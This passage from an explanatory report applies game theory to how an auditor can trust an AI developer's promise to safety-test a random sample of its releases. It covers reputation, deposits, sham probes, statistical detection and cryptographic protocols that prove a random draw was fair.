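How much this matters today depends on the *discount factor* δ, the weight the developer gives to a loss on the next release compared with the same loss now. The future cost adds up to 3.8(δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 3.8δ/(1 − δ). With a probability *q* that the breach comes to light, the developer runs the probe if

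*q* × 3.8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

The following table gives the smallest fine that is enough without reputation, and the smallest discount factor that is enough without a fine.

| Skipped probes that come to light | Fine | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 0.34 |
| Half | 4 | 0.51 |
| One in ten | 20 | 0.84 |
| One in a hundred | 200 | 0.98 |

A developer's discount factor reflects both its patience and the chance that the relationship ends. A company that discounts money at 10% a year and ships several releases a year cares almost as much about the next release as about this one, so its patience alone would be enough to reach 0.84. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) argue in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that, for companies that serve AI models for pay, the risk that an operator leaves matters far more than impatience. If the chance of ending after each release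 is 16%, the factor is 0.84 even for a perfectly patient developer, which can expect about six releases in all.

Reputation also fails if both sides know which release is the last. The developer has no reason to protect its reputation on that release, so it skips the probe, and the auditor audits in full. Behavior on the second-to-last release then can't affect what follows, so the promise fails there too, and by the same reasoning on every earlier release.

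The threat of endless full audits also deters the developer much less if it expects to be forgiven. The auditor loses 2.4 per release under the 60% policy and 3 during the punishment, so punishing leaves it 0.6 worse off per release. A developer that broke its word could therefore offer a fresh start, and both sides would gain by accepting. The threat is weaker still if the auditor has too few staff to audit every release in full.

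### Why inspectors without commitment become predictable

Reputation works particularly badly for random policies. Achim and Knoepfle study a principal who wants an agent to stay compliant over a long period. Random shocks can make the agent noncompliant, but the agent's effort makes this less likely. The agent reports whether it is compliant, and the principal can verify the report only with a costly inspection.

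In the principal's best equilibrium, the agent always works hard and reports honestly, and inspections are entirely predictable. They come at fixed intervals while the agent reports compliance. When the agent reports a breach, it pays fines and inspections stop until it recovers.

The agent works because it expects inspections. If a scheduled visit doesn't happen, the agent sees at once that oversight has lapsed and stops working, which leaves the principal worse off than if it had made the visit. With random dates, the agent can't tell a skipped visit from a day when none was due, so the principal can put off inspections without facing that penalty.

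*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021), the working version of the same paper, explains the proof. A principal that picks inspection dates at random must be equally well off with any date it might pick, or it would always choose the better one. It therefore does just as well by always inspecting on the earliest of those dates. This also keeps the agent honest, so the principal gains nothing by randomizing.

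A principal who can commit does better with random inspections, and sometimes much better. In an example with invented values, shocks arrive once a year on average, an agent making full effort has a 90% chance of staying compliant after each one, that effort lowers the agent's payoff by 1 a year, the maximum punishment is 50, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Under Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas, predictable inspections must then happen about every three years, while random inspections keep the agent equally honest at an average of one every 31 years. Random inspections can be less frequent because the agent faces some risk every day, whereas an agent who knows the date can hide a breach and hope to recover in time.

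Inspections can still be random without commitment if the principal accepts less than full effort from the agent. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) find that when trust is high, the principal inspects at random and the agent exerts some effort, but not full effort. Khalil's model also combines an inspector who is willing to randomise with some slack by the party being inspected.

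A leading developer can't replace random selection with a schedule, as an inspector can. The auditor would learn from a known schedule, just as from a published draw, which releases to audit in full, and the developer would lose the whole advantage of sampling. An inspector who gives up randomness only has to pay for more inspections.

Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that a regulator could keep inspections random without commitment by sampling from a large group and publishing the results. If it inspects a fixed number of firms each month, everyone can see whether it meets that total, but no firm can predict its own turn. They expect this to work much less well in industries with a few large companies, such as aircraft manufacturing. The same would presumably apply to a regulator of leading AI developers. A developer with many small releases could publish totals for those, but if the total is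 fixed, people can again count down the remaining probes.

### Giving the decision to someone else

Skipping a probe is tempting because whoever decides on it also pays for it. Wagner and Knoepfle propose separating these two roles, and point to German banking supervision. The European Central Bank or the German regulator BaFin, depending on the bank's size, schedules the audits, and the Bundesbank carries them out. The body that orders an audit doesn't bear its cost, so it has no reason to skip one. Outsourcing the whole job wouldn't help, because the contractor could then save money by skipping inspections.

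They also consider reimbursing the principal for each inspection, which works only if the payer knows the true cost. Paying less than the cost leaves the principal some reason to skip inspections, and paying more gives it a reason to inspect too often. The customer or insurer who pays for the developer's probes would have to estimate the cost of each probe, here 2, fairly accurately.

Delegation can also help when outsiders can verify only totals. For example, a government may be able to commit to the overall features of its income tax audits but not to the details, because the public can't check how the tax office divides its budget among taxpayers. In theory, the government usually does worse than it would with full commitment if it controls the details itself, but it can reach the full-commitment outcome by delegating them to a manager under a simple incentive scheme based only on aggregate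 results.

A developer could try the same by promising its head of red-teaming a bonus for completing 60 probes in every 100 releases. The manager wants the bonus and doesn't care about the 2 that the company saves by skipping a probe. But the bonus depends only on the count, so it gives the manager no reason to follow the random draw. A manager who picked the 60 easiest releases would earn the full bonus, and if all the serious flaws were in the other 40, the auditor would lose as much as if nobody had probed anything.

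The arrangement also works only if the developer can't make a private deal with the manager. In *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, Khalil and Lawarree (2006) examine collusion between an auditor and the audited party when the principal can't commit to auditing. They find that if the auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be completely useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud don't make auditing worthwhile. They argue that this creates a demand for independent external auditors. A head of red-teaming whose salary and promotion depend on the people who want to ship is easy to compromise, so someone outside the company would need to protect the bonus.

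### Paying in advance

The developer can also pay for its probes before it is tempted to skip them. If it has paid an outside testing firm and can't get the money back, skipping a probe saves no money. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) addresses an inspector's version of this, in which a committed budget has to deliver a target audit probability across many inspected parties.

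The number of releases selected by independent draws varies, so a committed budget has to cover more than the average. Ten releases at a 60% rate need six probes on average, but a budget has to cover eight to be enough about 95% of the time. If unused probes expire, the developer pays 1.6 per release instead of 1.2. With 100 releases, 68 probes give the same level of cover, and the cost falls to 1.36 per release. Committing a budget is therefore cheaper per release for a developer with many releases, or for several developers who share a fund. Even 1.6 is less than the 2 per release the developer would pay to probe everything.

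Prepayment removes only part of the saving from skipping an audit. The developer can hire staff and reserve computers in advance, but it can't prepay the cost of launching a week late. If it has already spent 1.5 of the total cost of 2 on staff and equipment, skipping still saves 0.5, and the fine needed to deter skipping when one breach in ten comes to light falls from 20 to 5.

Dilmé and Garrett show that start-up costs can have a similar effect without any contract. In their model, a regulator that has been idle must pay extra to begin inspecting again. Their example is the US Federal Trade Commission, which had to set up a forensics laboratory and hire experts before it could pursue large companies over privacy. After a conviction, firms believe the regulator is probably still active, so fewer of them offend. The regulator then has little to find, but it may keep inspecting for a while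 to avoid paying the start-up cost again. As time passes without another conviction, firms come to think it has stopped, and offending rises to its old level.

For much the same reason, a developer with a permanent red team is less tempted to break its promise than one that assembles a team for each probe. However, the effect in the model disappears as start-up costs shrink, and it always fades between convictions, so it supports the promise only temporarily.

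### A deposit the developer can lose

A fine is worth little if the developer can refuse to pay or goes out of business. A deposit avoids this problem because the developer hands over the money in advance. Shang and colleagues analyse deposits in *restaking*, an arrangement in which owners of the cryptocurrency ether take coins that already secure one network and also pledge them as collateral for other services. In their example, a company promises to answer queries with a particular AI model but could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. The protocol reruns a random share of the queries, and a company caught cheating loses part of its deposit.

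The usual test compares the saving from cheating on one query with the expected penalty. If the protocol checks a query with probability *c* and takes a share α of the stake *S* when it catches cheating, cheating on one query is unprofitable when *c*α*S* is at least the saving. Shang and colleagues show that this condition isn't enough to deter cheating over many rounds, because each penalty shrinks the stake and makes later penalties smaller, while the saving from cheating stays the same.

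The running example has the same weakness. Suppose the deposit is the developer's only reason to keep its promise, one in ten skipped probes is discovered, and each discovery costs the developer a fifth of the deposit. A deposit of 100 makes a single skip unprofitable, since the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2. But with a discount factor of 0.95 per release, skipping every probe is still profitable unless the deposit is at least about 123. The required deposit grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, so patience makes this kind of deposit less effective, even though it helps reputation.

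Taking the whole stake at the first discovery would close the gap, but a single false alarm would then ruin an honest company. Shang and colleagues instead increase penalties as a company's record worsens, raise the audit rate when its behaviour looks suspicious, and keep the stake at risk for a period after it asks to leave.

In one calculation, the company saves 0.25 of its fee by cheating and has a stake of only 0.3 of a fee. With a discount factor of 0.95 and penalties that don't depend on its record, no constant audit rate is high enough to deter cheating, because the stake would have to exceed 4.75 fees. If the penalties do depend on the record, a constant rate of 37% is enough. If the audit rate also rises with suspicion, the baseline rate can fall to 14.5%. Much of the improvement comes from the penalties, and the responsive audits mainly reduce the amount of checking.

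The guarantee covers only companies that cheat at a steady rate, and whether it extends to every strategy remains open. In simulations with penalties close to those of a deployed service, a company that cheated at the most profitable steady rate still earned about 3% more than an honest one. The model also assumes that the protocol is committed to its audit rule. Software can provide that commitment when the audit consists of rerunning queries, but no comparable software can check whether a red team worked thoroughly. A person or body would still have to check that reliably and decide when to take a developer's deposit.

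### The case for keeping discretion

Even a commitment that works has a drawback, because the party that made it can't respond to what it learns later. Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, compare an enforcer that announces a fixed level of investigation with one that waits to see how serious an offence is. For example, an environmental agency could promise to investigate every oil spill equally, or it could decide how much to investigate each spill after seeing its size.

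An agency that promises a fixed level of investigation deters polluters directly, but it then investigates small spills more than the damage justifies. A flexible agency matches its effort to the damage, and polluters who expect this keep their spills smaller to attract less attention. The agency does better under either arrangement than when it and the polluters act without seeing each other's choice.

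Whether flexibility or commitment is better depends on how strongly each side reacts. Flexibility is better when sanctions are low, because promising to investigate then does little to deter offences. Commitment is better when the cost of extra investigation rises slowly. In that case, a flexible enforcer would investigate large offences intensively and small ones hardly at all, so an offender could escape most of the scrutiny by committing a slightly smaller offence.

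In the running example, suppose that one release in ten is risky, and that when nobody has probed a release, the auditor loses 42 by giving it a light review if it is risky and 2 if it is ordinary. The average loss is still 6. Only the developer can tell which releases are risky. Under a uniform 60% policy, the developer loses 1.2 and the auditor loses 2.4. If the developer instead probed every risky release and no others, it would lose only 0.2 and the auditor only 1.8, so both would be better off with far fewer probes.

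But the auditor would have to trust the developer to choose those releases, and without a commitment, the developer in this example would probe none of them. Leshem and Tabbach's enforcer investigates without a commitment because catching the offender undoes part of the harm, for instance by recovering stolen goods. A developer has a comparable motive only if it expects to bear enough of the harm from its own flaws. Their comparison also assumes that the enforcer can commit only to a single level of investigation for all offences. A developer that could commit to probing every release in a clearly defined risky class would keep most of the benefit of targeting, provided that outsiders could check which releases belonged in that class. Otherwise, it could commit to a minimum level of random probing and remain free to add probes where it sees danger, but the auditor could safely rely only on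 the minimum.

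## Game theory: what the auditor can observe

Fines, deposits and reputation deter only the breaches that somebody notices. They also do little for an honest developer if the auditor can't tell that it is honest. Even a small gap in what the follower sees can remove most of the advantage a leader gained by moving first.

### A report that is almost always right

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move exactly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) relaxed only the second assumption and found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

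Suppose the developer in the running example irreversibly decides whether to probe a release, and the auditor then receives a report of that decision. If the report is always right, the auditor does a light review after a probe and a full audit otherwise. The developer therefore probes, and the losses are 2 / 0.

Now suppose one report in a hundred is wrong. If the auditor were certain that the developer probes every release, it would treat a report of "no probe" as a mistake and do a light review anyway. The developer could then skip the probe at no risk, so the auditor's certainty would be misplaced. Huck and Müller (1998) explain in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that a follower who is sure which action the leader took never gains by adapting to the signal. The only equilibrium in which neither side randomises is the one without commitment, where the developer skips the probe,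 the auditor does a full audit whatever the report says, and the losses are 5 / 3.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. With 1% errors, the running example has three equilibria.

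| Developer probes | Auditor's response to "probe" | Auditor's response to "no probe" | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Full audit | Full audit | 5 / 3 |
| 1% of releases | Light review 41% of the time | Full audit | 4.98 / 3 |
| 99% of releases | Light review | Full audit 41% of the time | 2.02 / 0.06 |

In the last of these, the developer probes 9,900 releases out of 10,000 and skips 100. The reports list 99 of the probed releases and 99 of the skipped ones as unprobed. A report of "no probe" is therefore right half the time, which leaves the auditor indifferent between its two choices. It does a full audit after 41% of these reports, just often enough to make probing worthwhile for the developer.

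Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's example with 99% accurate signals and found the same three types. The equilibrium with high commitment exists in Bagwell's example if the signal is at least 75% accurate, and in the running example if it is at least 70% accurate. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to many leaders and followers. They showed that for almost all payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise has a close counterpart when the noise is small, though some outcomes may have none.

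### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, which selects the equilibrium near the leader's preferred outcome. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked instead where players would end up if they learned from experience.

They first studied large populations in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Without noise, play that starts close enough to the leader's preferred outcome stays close and settles on an equilibrium that produces it. With noise, play that starts near the no-commitment equilibrium moves to that equilibrium, and a sizeable range of starting points still leads there even as the noise vanishes. In the standard version of this process, play near the high-commitment equilibrium circles it without settling.

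In finite populations where players occasionally experiment at random, the equilibrium without commitment prevails in the long run if the population is larger than 1 divided by the error rate, which is 100 players at a 1% error rate. Only one of the learning processes that Oechssler and Schlag studied reliably favours the leader as the noise vanishes. It requires players to know the exact mix of strategies in the other population, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic. The published version, *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000), concludes that almost all the processes allow the equilibrium without commitment, and many lead only to it.

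These results are weak evidence about AI developers and auditors, who are few and talk to each other, unlike the members of a large anonymous population. In Huck and Müller's laboratory test, experienced players ended up close to the leader's preferred outcome. But the favourable equilibrium requires the auditor to do a full audit after exactly the right fraction of bad reports and ignore the rest. If the auditor came to trust the developer completely and stopped responding to bad reports, the developer would have a reason to stop probing.

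The same problem arises if observing the developer takes effort. An auditor who already expects a probe has no reason to spend an hour reading the developer's records, and a developer that knows nobody will read them has no reason to probe. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader takes even a little effort, equilibrium payoffs fall to what they would be if nobody could observe the leader. Commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, however, finds that in contests where the follower can spend more effort to get a more precise signal, there is always a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

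### From a single act to a policy

In Bagwell's model, the leader takes one action and the follower observes it imperfectly. When a developer announces a sampling policy, the corresponding action is the sampling rate it actually applies. The auditor can read the announcement without error, but the announcement is only a claim about that rate. To estimate the actual rate, the auditor has to rely on records, interviews and past draws, all of which can mislead.

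Bagwell's argument then applies to the rate at which the developer probes its releases. An auditor who is sure that this rate is 60% will attribute any sign of a lower one to chance, so the developer can lower it without raising suspicion. The argument holds only if every piece of evidence could appear under any true rate. If software selects the releases and any override leaves a trace, the auditor can't attribute that trace to chance.

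Noise about an individual draw is different from uncertainty about the policy. Athanasakos and Perlaza (2024) study zero-sum games in which the follower knows the leader's probabilities exactly and also gets a noisy observation of the action she drew. Similarly, in the running example, a leaked hint about whether release 15 got a probe would not change the commitment to 60%.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to the training of AI systems by trial and error, points out that a player is not a leader if the other player can't observe its policy at all.

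### Actions that look the same

An auditor will often see some differences in what a developer does and miss others. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) models this by sorting the leader's actions into sets. The follower can tell which set an action belongs to, but not which action within the set the leader took. For example, an observer might see whether a guard stands at the front gate but not which of two hidden posts a guard occupies.

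A leader watched over many rounds can build a reputation for how often she uses each set. She can't build one for what she does within a set, because nobody sees it. Two of her mixed strategies, σ and σ′, are *indistinguishable* if they give every set *S* the same total probability, σ(*S*) = σ′(*S*). A pair of strategies has *no undetectable beneficial deviations* if

- the follower's strategy is a best response to the leader's, and
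- the leader can't do better by switching to any strategy indistinguishable from her own.

The second condition holds exactly when every action the leader uses is her best within its set. She may still prefer an action from another set, but switching to it would be detectable. The leader's optimum is the pair that gives her the highest payoff among those that meet both conditions. This is her best Nash equilibrium if all her actions look alike, and her best full commitment if they all look different.

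In Conitzer's four-row example, the leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second, and larger payoffs are better.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Without commitment, the leader plays a, which is her best row against either column. The follower responds with B, and she gets 2.

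With full commitment, the leader plays a and b half the time each. The follower is then indifferent and plays A, by the usual assumption that he breaks ties in her favour. She gets the average of 7 and 6, which is 6.5.

Suppose the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d. The follower then has no reason to believe a promise to play b, because a always gives the leader a higher payoff and looks the same. But the leader can still promise to play c or d half the time. In the best arrangement, she plays a and d with probability 1/2 each, and the follower plays A and B with probability 1/2 each. Her expected payoff is then 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, for an average of 3.5.

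The follower is willing to play A half the time only because the leader plays d at least half the time. The leader is willing to play d because c and d both earn her 2.5. If the follower played A more often than B, c would earn the leader more than d, so she would secretly switch to c, and the follower would then prefer B. This limits how much the leader can gain by committing to only the visible part of her behaviour.

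### Real probes and sham ones

A developer can exploit such a gap by running a *sham probe*, a test that is too superficial to find serious flaws but produces the same public report as a real one. Suppose a sham probe costs 0.5 in staff time and paperwork.

| | Light review | Full audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | 2 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
| **Sham** | 0.5 / 6 | 5.5 / 3 |
| **Skip** | 0 / 6 | 5 / 3 |

If the auditor sees only whether a report exists, it can identify a skip but can't tell a probe from a sham. The developer can then commit only to how often it publishes reports. It loses 1.5 less with a sham than with a probe, however the auditor responds, so every report comes from a sham. The auditor expects this and does a full audit every time. A developer that committed to reports on 60% of its releases would lose 5.3, while one that published none would lose 5. The developer therefore does better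 to publish none, and the outcome is the same as without commitment.

Conitzer's leader kept part of her gain because her less tempting set contained an action, d, that she was willing to play and that pleased the follower. The developer has no such action. If the auditor could instead recognise a real probe but couldn't tell a sham from a skip, there would still be two sets, but the developer could then commit to a rate of real probes and would lose only about 1.

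Which actions the auditor can tell apart matters a great deal. Conitzer constructs games in which the leader gets almost the highest possible payoff if all her actions look different, but almost nothing if any two look alike. In other games he constructs, she gets nearly the highest payoff when her actions are divided into any two distinguishable sets. In randomly generated games, the first division into two sets provided most of the value of commitment. That average result is not very reassuring here, because a developer that wants to save money will look for a cheap substitute that the auditor can't recognise.

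### Estimating the rate from past draws

Even if every report is genuine, the auditor sees only individual draws and has to infer the rate from them. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) models a follower who sees *N* independent draws from the leader's strategy, uses the observed frequencies to estimate that strategy, and chooses the best response to the estimate. Both sides accept that the leader follows a fixed strategy, so the follower is uncertain only about its probabilities.

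In one example, the leader does best by playing one of her two actions half the time, which ideally gives her a payoff of 1/2. If the follower thinks the probability is even slightly higher, it switches to a response that gives her −1/2. The follower estimates the probability from how often it has seen her play that action, and the estimate is too high about half the time, so she averages about 0. More observations don't help, because they bring the estimate closer to 1/2 but it is still too high about half the time.

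Muthukumar and Sahai prove that when the leader has two actions, some of this loss remains after any large number of observations if her best commitment is mixed and her payoff jumps at that commitment. The theorem of Bulinski and colleagues implies that mixed commitments almost always have such a jump when payoffs are random. Zero-sum games have no such jump, and in them the follower's errors can only help the leader.

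In the running example, suppose the developer publishes its draws once the reviews are over. The auditor does a light review if the developer probed more than half of the past releases on record. The developer's average loss then depends on its probing rate and on the length of that record.

| Probing rate | 11 past releases | 101 past releases | 1,001 past releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
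| 55% | 2.93 | 1.88 | 1.10 |
| 60% | 2.43 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 70% | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 80% | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

At a rate of 50%, the auditor does a full audit half the time, however long the record is. Among the rates shown, the developer does best with 80% when the record covers 11 releases, 60% when it covers 101, and 55% when it covers 1,001. With a short record, the developer does better overall with the extra probes because they make it less likely that an unlucky run will lead to a full audit.

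In general, Muthukumar and Sahai recommend that the leader keep a margin from the boundary and widen it when the follower has fewer observations. Her shortfall from the ideal payoff then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√*N*. In simulated security games with five targets, commitments with this margin did much better on average than the textbook commitment, even with many observations. They also show that any gain a leader could make beyond the ideal payoff by misleading the follower shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*N*, so she has little reason to obscure her rate when the record is long.

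### How many releases an auditor needs

An auditor may also want to check whether the developer is keeping its promise. A simple statistical test starts from the assumption that the announced rate *r* is true and raises an alarm if the number of probes is implausibly low. Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest developer and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is only *s*. By the normal approximation, it needs about

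*n* = [(1.645 √(*r*(1 − *r*)) + 0.842 √(*s*(1 − *s*))) / (*r* − *s*)]²

releases. For an announced rate of 60%, this gives the following numbers.

| True rate | Releases needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16 |
| 40% | 38 |
| 50% | 151 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 59% | about 14,900 |

If a company ships ten models a year, an auditor would need almost four years of records to reliably tell a rate of 60% from one of 40%, and about fifteen years to tell 60% from 50%. By then, the staff, the models and probably the policy would have changed. In the running example, the light review stops being the auditor's better choice at a rate of 50%, so the auditor is unlikely to detect the most important shortfall in time.

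When a company has few releases, outsiders can check a promise to probe every one without years of data, because a single confirmed skip shows that the promise was broken. In return for this, the policy costs 0.8 more per release than a 60% policy.

Random sampling is better suited to things a developer produces in large numbers, such as logged conversations, code changes or runs of its internal AI agents. If a developer promises expert review of a random 1% of its conversations, an auditor needs records of only about 2,000 conversations to distinguish a 1% review rate from 0.5%. A busy service could produce that many within minutes.

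A large sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, however, if one decision affects many items. A manager who cancels a week's reviews, for example, removes thousands of items from the sample at once. Suppose conversations come in daily batches of 1,000, and the correlation between whether any two in the same batch are reviewed is 0.1. The standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101. Distinguishing a 60% review rate from a 50% rate then takes about 15,000 conversations, or 15 days of records, instead of 151 conversations. Reviewing conversations also finds problems only after release, so it can't replace a probe meant to stop a dangerous model from shipping.

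All these figures assume that the auditor has to infer the rate from how often probes occur. A cryptographic proof that each draw was fair would make that inference unnecessary.

### Keeping the rate but choosing the items

A developer can thoroughly probe exactly 60% of its releases and still defeat the purpose of random selection by choosing which ones to probe. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) analyses this kind of deviation. A sender announces a rule for attaching messages to items, such as grades to students. The receiver sees each item's message and how often the sender uses each message overall, but not how she assigns them. The sender can therefore secretly depart from her rule as long as the overall frequencies stay the same. Lin and Liu call the rule *credible* if no such departure would benefit her.

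Their first example is a seller of used cars, 30% of which are good and 70% bad. A buyer wants a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller gets 2 for any car she sells, while an unsold car is worth 1 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If she could commit to a rule for which cars to pass, she would pass all the good ones and three sevenths of the bad ones. Then 60% of the cars would pass, half of those would be good, and buyers would buy them.

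But buyers see only that 60% pass and 40% fail. The seller can fail every good car and pass an equal number of bad ones without changing these totals. She then sells as many cars as before but keeps the good ones, which raises her average payoff per car from 1.2 to 1.5. Buyers who anticipate the swap won't trust a pass. No grading rule that is credible in this sense leads to any sales, so her average payoff is 0.3.

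In the second example, a school grades students for employers. The proportions are the same, and an employer will hire a student who is at least 50% likely to be able. The school gets a payoff of 2 for placing an able student and 1 for placing a weak one. Its best rule also passes 60% of students, but passing a weak student in place of an able one would lower its payoff by 1, so it has no reason to cheat.

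Credibility depends on whether the sender and the receiver want the same items to get the favourable treatment. Under Lin and Liu's general test, a policy is credible exactly when the sender can't raise its total payoff by rotating the receiver's actions among any list of items. In a rotation, each item gets the action the receiver took towards the next item, and the last item gets the first's. If the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the quality of the items, every policy is credible.

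The auditor in the running example knows only the overall rate when it chooses its review, whereas Lin and Liu's receiver sees a message for each item. The developer still has much the same incentive to swap items as their sender. Suppose again that one release in ten is risky, and that a light review of an unprobed release costs the auditor 42 if the release is risky and 2 if it is ordinary. Suppose also that a probe costs the developer 11 for a risky release, because it takes longer and is more likely to delay the launch, and 1 for an ordinary one, so the average cost of a probe is still 2.

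If the developer probes only ordinary releases, it keeps the rate at 60% but cuts its loss from 1.2 to 0.6. All the risky releases now ship unprobed, and the auditor's average loss from a light review doubles from 2.4 to 4.8. An auditor who expects this does a full audit instead.

A count alone can still bind the developer if it is high enough. Up to a rate of 90%, the developer can meet the count by probing only ordinary releases. At 93%, it must also probe three tenths of the risky ones. This lowers the auditor's loss from a light review to 2.94, just below its loss from a full audit. The developer loses 1.23, hardly more than under an honest 60% policy, because most of the extra probes add little to its loss.

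The result also depends on which releases the developer would rather probe. Suppose probing a risky release saves the developer 10.5 in later repairs. It would still prefer to skip every probe, but if it had to fill a quota, it would start with the risky releases, like the school that prefers to place able students. At a rate of 60%, only ordinary releases would go unprobed, and the auditor would lose 0.8, less than under random selection. If all probes cost the developer the same, it would gain nothing by departing from the random draw. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the riskiest releases are also the ones the developer least wants to probe.

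Publishing a separate audit rate for each risk class would prevent swaps between classes, if outsiders can check the classification. It would also make each rate harder to verify. If one release in ten is risky, it takes about 1,510 releases to collect the 151 risky ones needed to tell a 60% rate from a 50% rate.

Another remedy is to let someone else choose the items. Conitzer extends his model with a trusted mediator that privately tells each player what to do and afterwards publishes what it told the leader. An independent body could play this role by drawing the releases, telling the developer which ones to probe, and publishing the list once the reviews are over. Publication is essential because a leader whose instructions stay secret may gain by ignoring them. In one of Conitzer's examples, she can raise her payoff from 2 to about 2.33 by departing from the mediator's recommendations,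 while the follower sees each set of actions exactly as often as if she had complied.

The mediator must also keep the leader from learning what it told the follower. In another of Conitzer's examples, the leader's payoff is about 6.3 if she doesn't know the follower's instructions. If she knew them, she could get about 10.3 without being detected, so the follower would stop obeying the mediator and she would end up with less than 6.3. Likewise, a developer would be better off not knowing in advance which of its releases the auditor will inspect in full.

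## Protocols for proving that a random draw was fair

The developer first fixes the list of items and the selection rule, and then a public random number that it couldn't have known in advance determines the sample. An auditor who can check every draw this way doesn't need years of records to estimate the developer's rate, or Conitzer's trusted mediator to choose the items.

NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, a project page from the US standards agency, describes this procedure in general form. The user publishes a statement *S* of what it will do, waits for a public random value *R*, and computes the seed Hash(*S* ‖ *R*), where ‖ joins the two. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes whenever the file does, and nobody knows how to make two files with the same one. The seed determines every random choice, so a user who changed the statement afterwards would get a different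 draw.

### A list of 1,000 items at 5%

Suppose a developer promises expert review of 5% of its internal AI agents' runs, and 1,000 runs finished last month. The steps here follow NoCherry, a protocol from *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026). It is designed mainly for private AI benchmarks, whose owners want to show outsiders that the questions are sound but can't publish them without spoiling the test.

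The developer starts by hashing the log of each run. It adds a random string, called a *salt*, to each hash and hashes the result again. Without the salt, anyone who guessed what a log contained could hash the guess and look for a match on the list. The 1,000 resulting values are *cryptographic commitments*. They are *binding*, because the developer can't later swap one log for another, and *hiding*, because outsiders can't read the logs from them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing language-model services, describes the same construction.

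The developer must also commit to the selection rule. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) advises users to specify the source and exact time of the random value they will use, the items to choose from, the number to select, the program that selects them, and what happens if the value never appears. The program has to be deterministic, so that anyone who reruns it gets the same sample. In NoCherry, the developer puts the rule and the 1,000 values into one signed file of roughly 67 kilobytes and sends it to several independently run servers. Each server records when the file arrived and returns a signed receipt.

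After the developer signs, NoCherry draws the sample using a random value from a public network that issues one every three seconds. It uses the value due two rounds after the one current at signing, so the sample is determined three to six seconds after the developer signs.

The program can shuffle the list and take exactly 50 runs, or it can compute a number for each run from the random value and the commitments and select the runs whose numbers fall in the lowest 5% of the possible range. The second method selects 50 runs on average, and between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time. An exact quota does no harm here because the program selects all 50 at once, after all the runs have finished, so no one can use the number of audits left to predict whether a later run will be selected.

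The developer then hands over the 50 selected logs with their salts. Anyone who holds them can recompute the hashes, rerun the selection and confirm that these are the right 50, even if the servers have since shut down. A laptop can check a receipt for a list of 100,000 items in less than a quarter of a second. The other 950 logs stay private. If the developer doesn't produce a selected log, the auditor should count it as a failure.

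NoCherry stops there, but a developer that promised reviews should also publish who reviewed each of the 50 runs, when, what they found and what changed as a result. Everyone knows which 50 runs belong in that record, so a gap shows that the developer broke its promise.

The sample still has the usual weakness against rare faults.

| Bad items among the 1,000 | Chance that the 50 include at least one |
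|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 93% |

Karamuk and colleagues build on older practice, including a 2004 internet procedure for picking committee members from a published pool. Nobody has deployed the current version of NoCherry in production, and its planned first use is a video benchmark that several institutions will run together. *OVIG* (2026) proposes the same order of events for checking AI training. The company training the model posts commitments to the finished model and to saved states from training. A later public random value, hashed with those commitments, selects the stretches of training that a committee will replay.

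### Where the random number comes from

*Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) showed how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin at a distance. In the simplest version, Alice picks a secret whole number and sends Bob a scrambled form of it that he can't reverse. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even, and the result of the toss is whether he guessed right. Alice knows the result immediately and can prove it later by revealing the number. She can't switch to another number, because it wouldn't match the scrambled form. The security of Blum's full version depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

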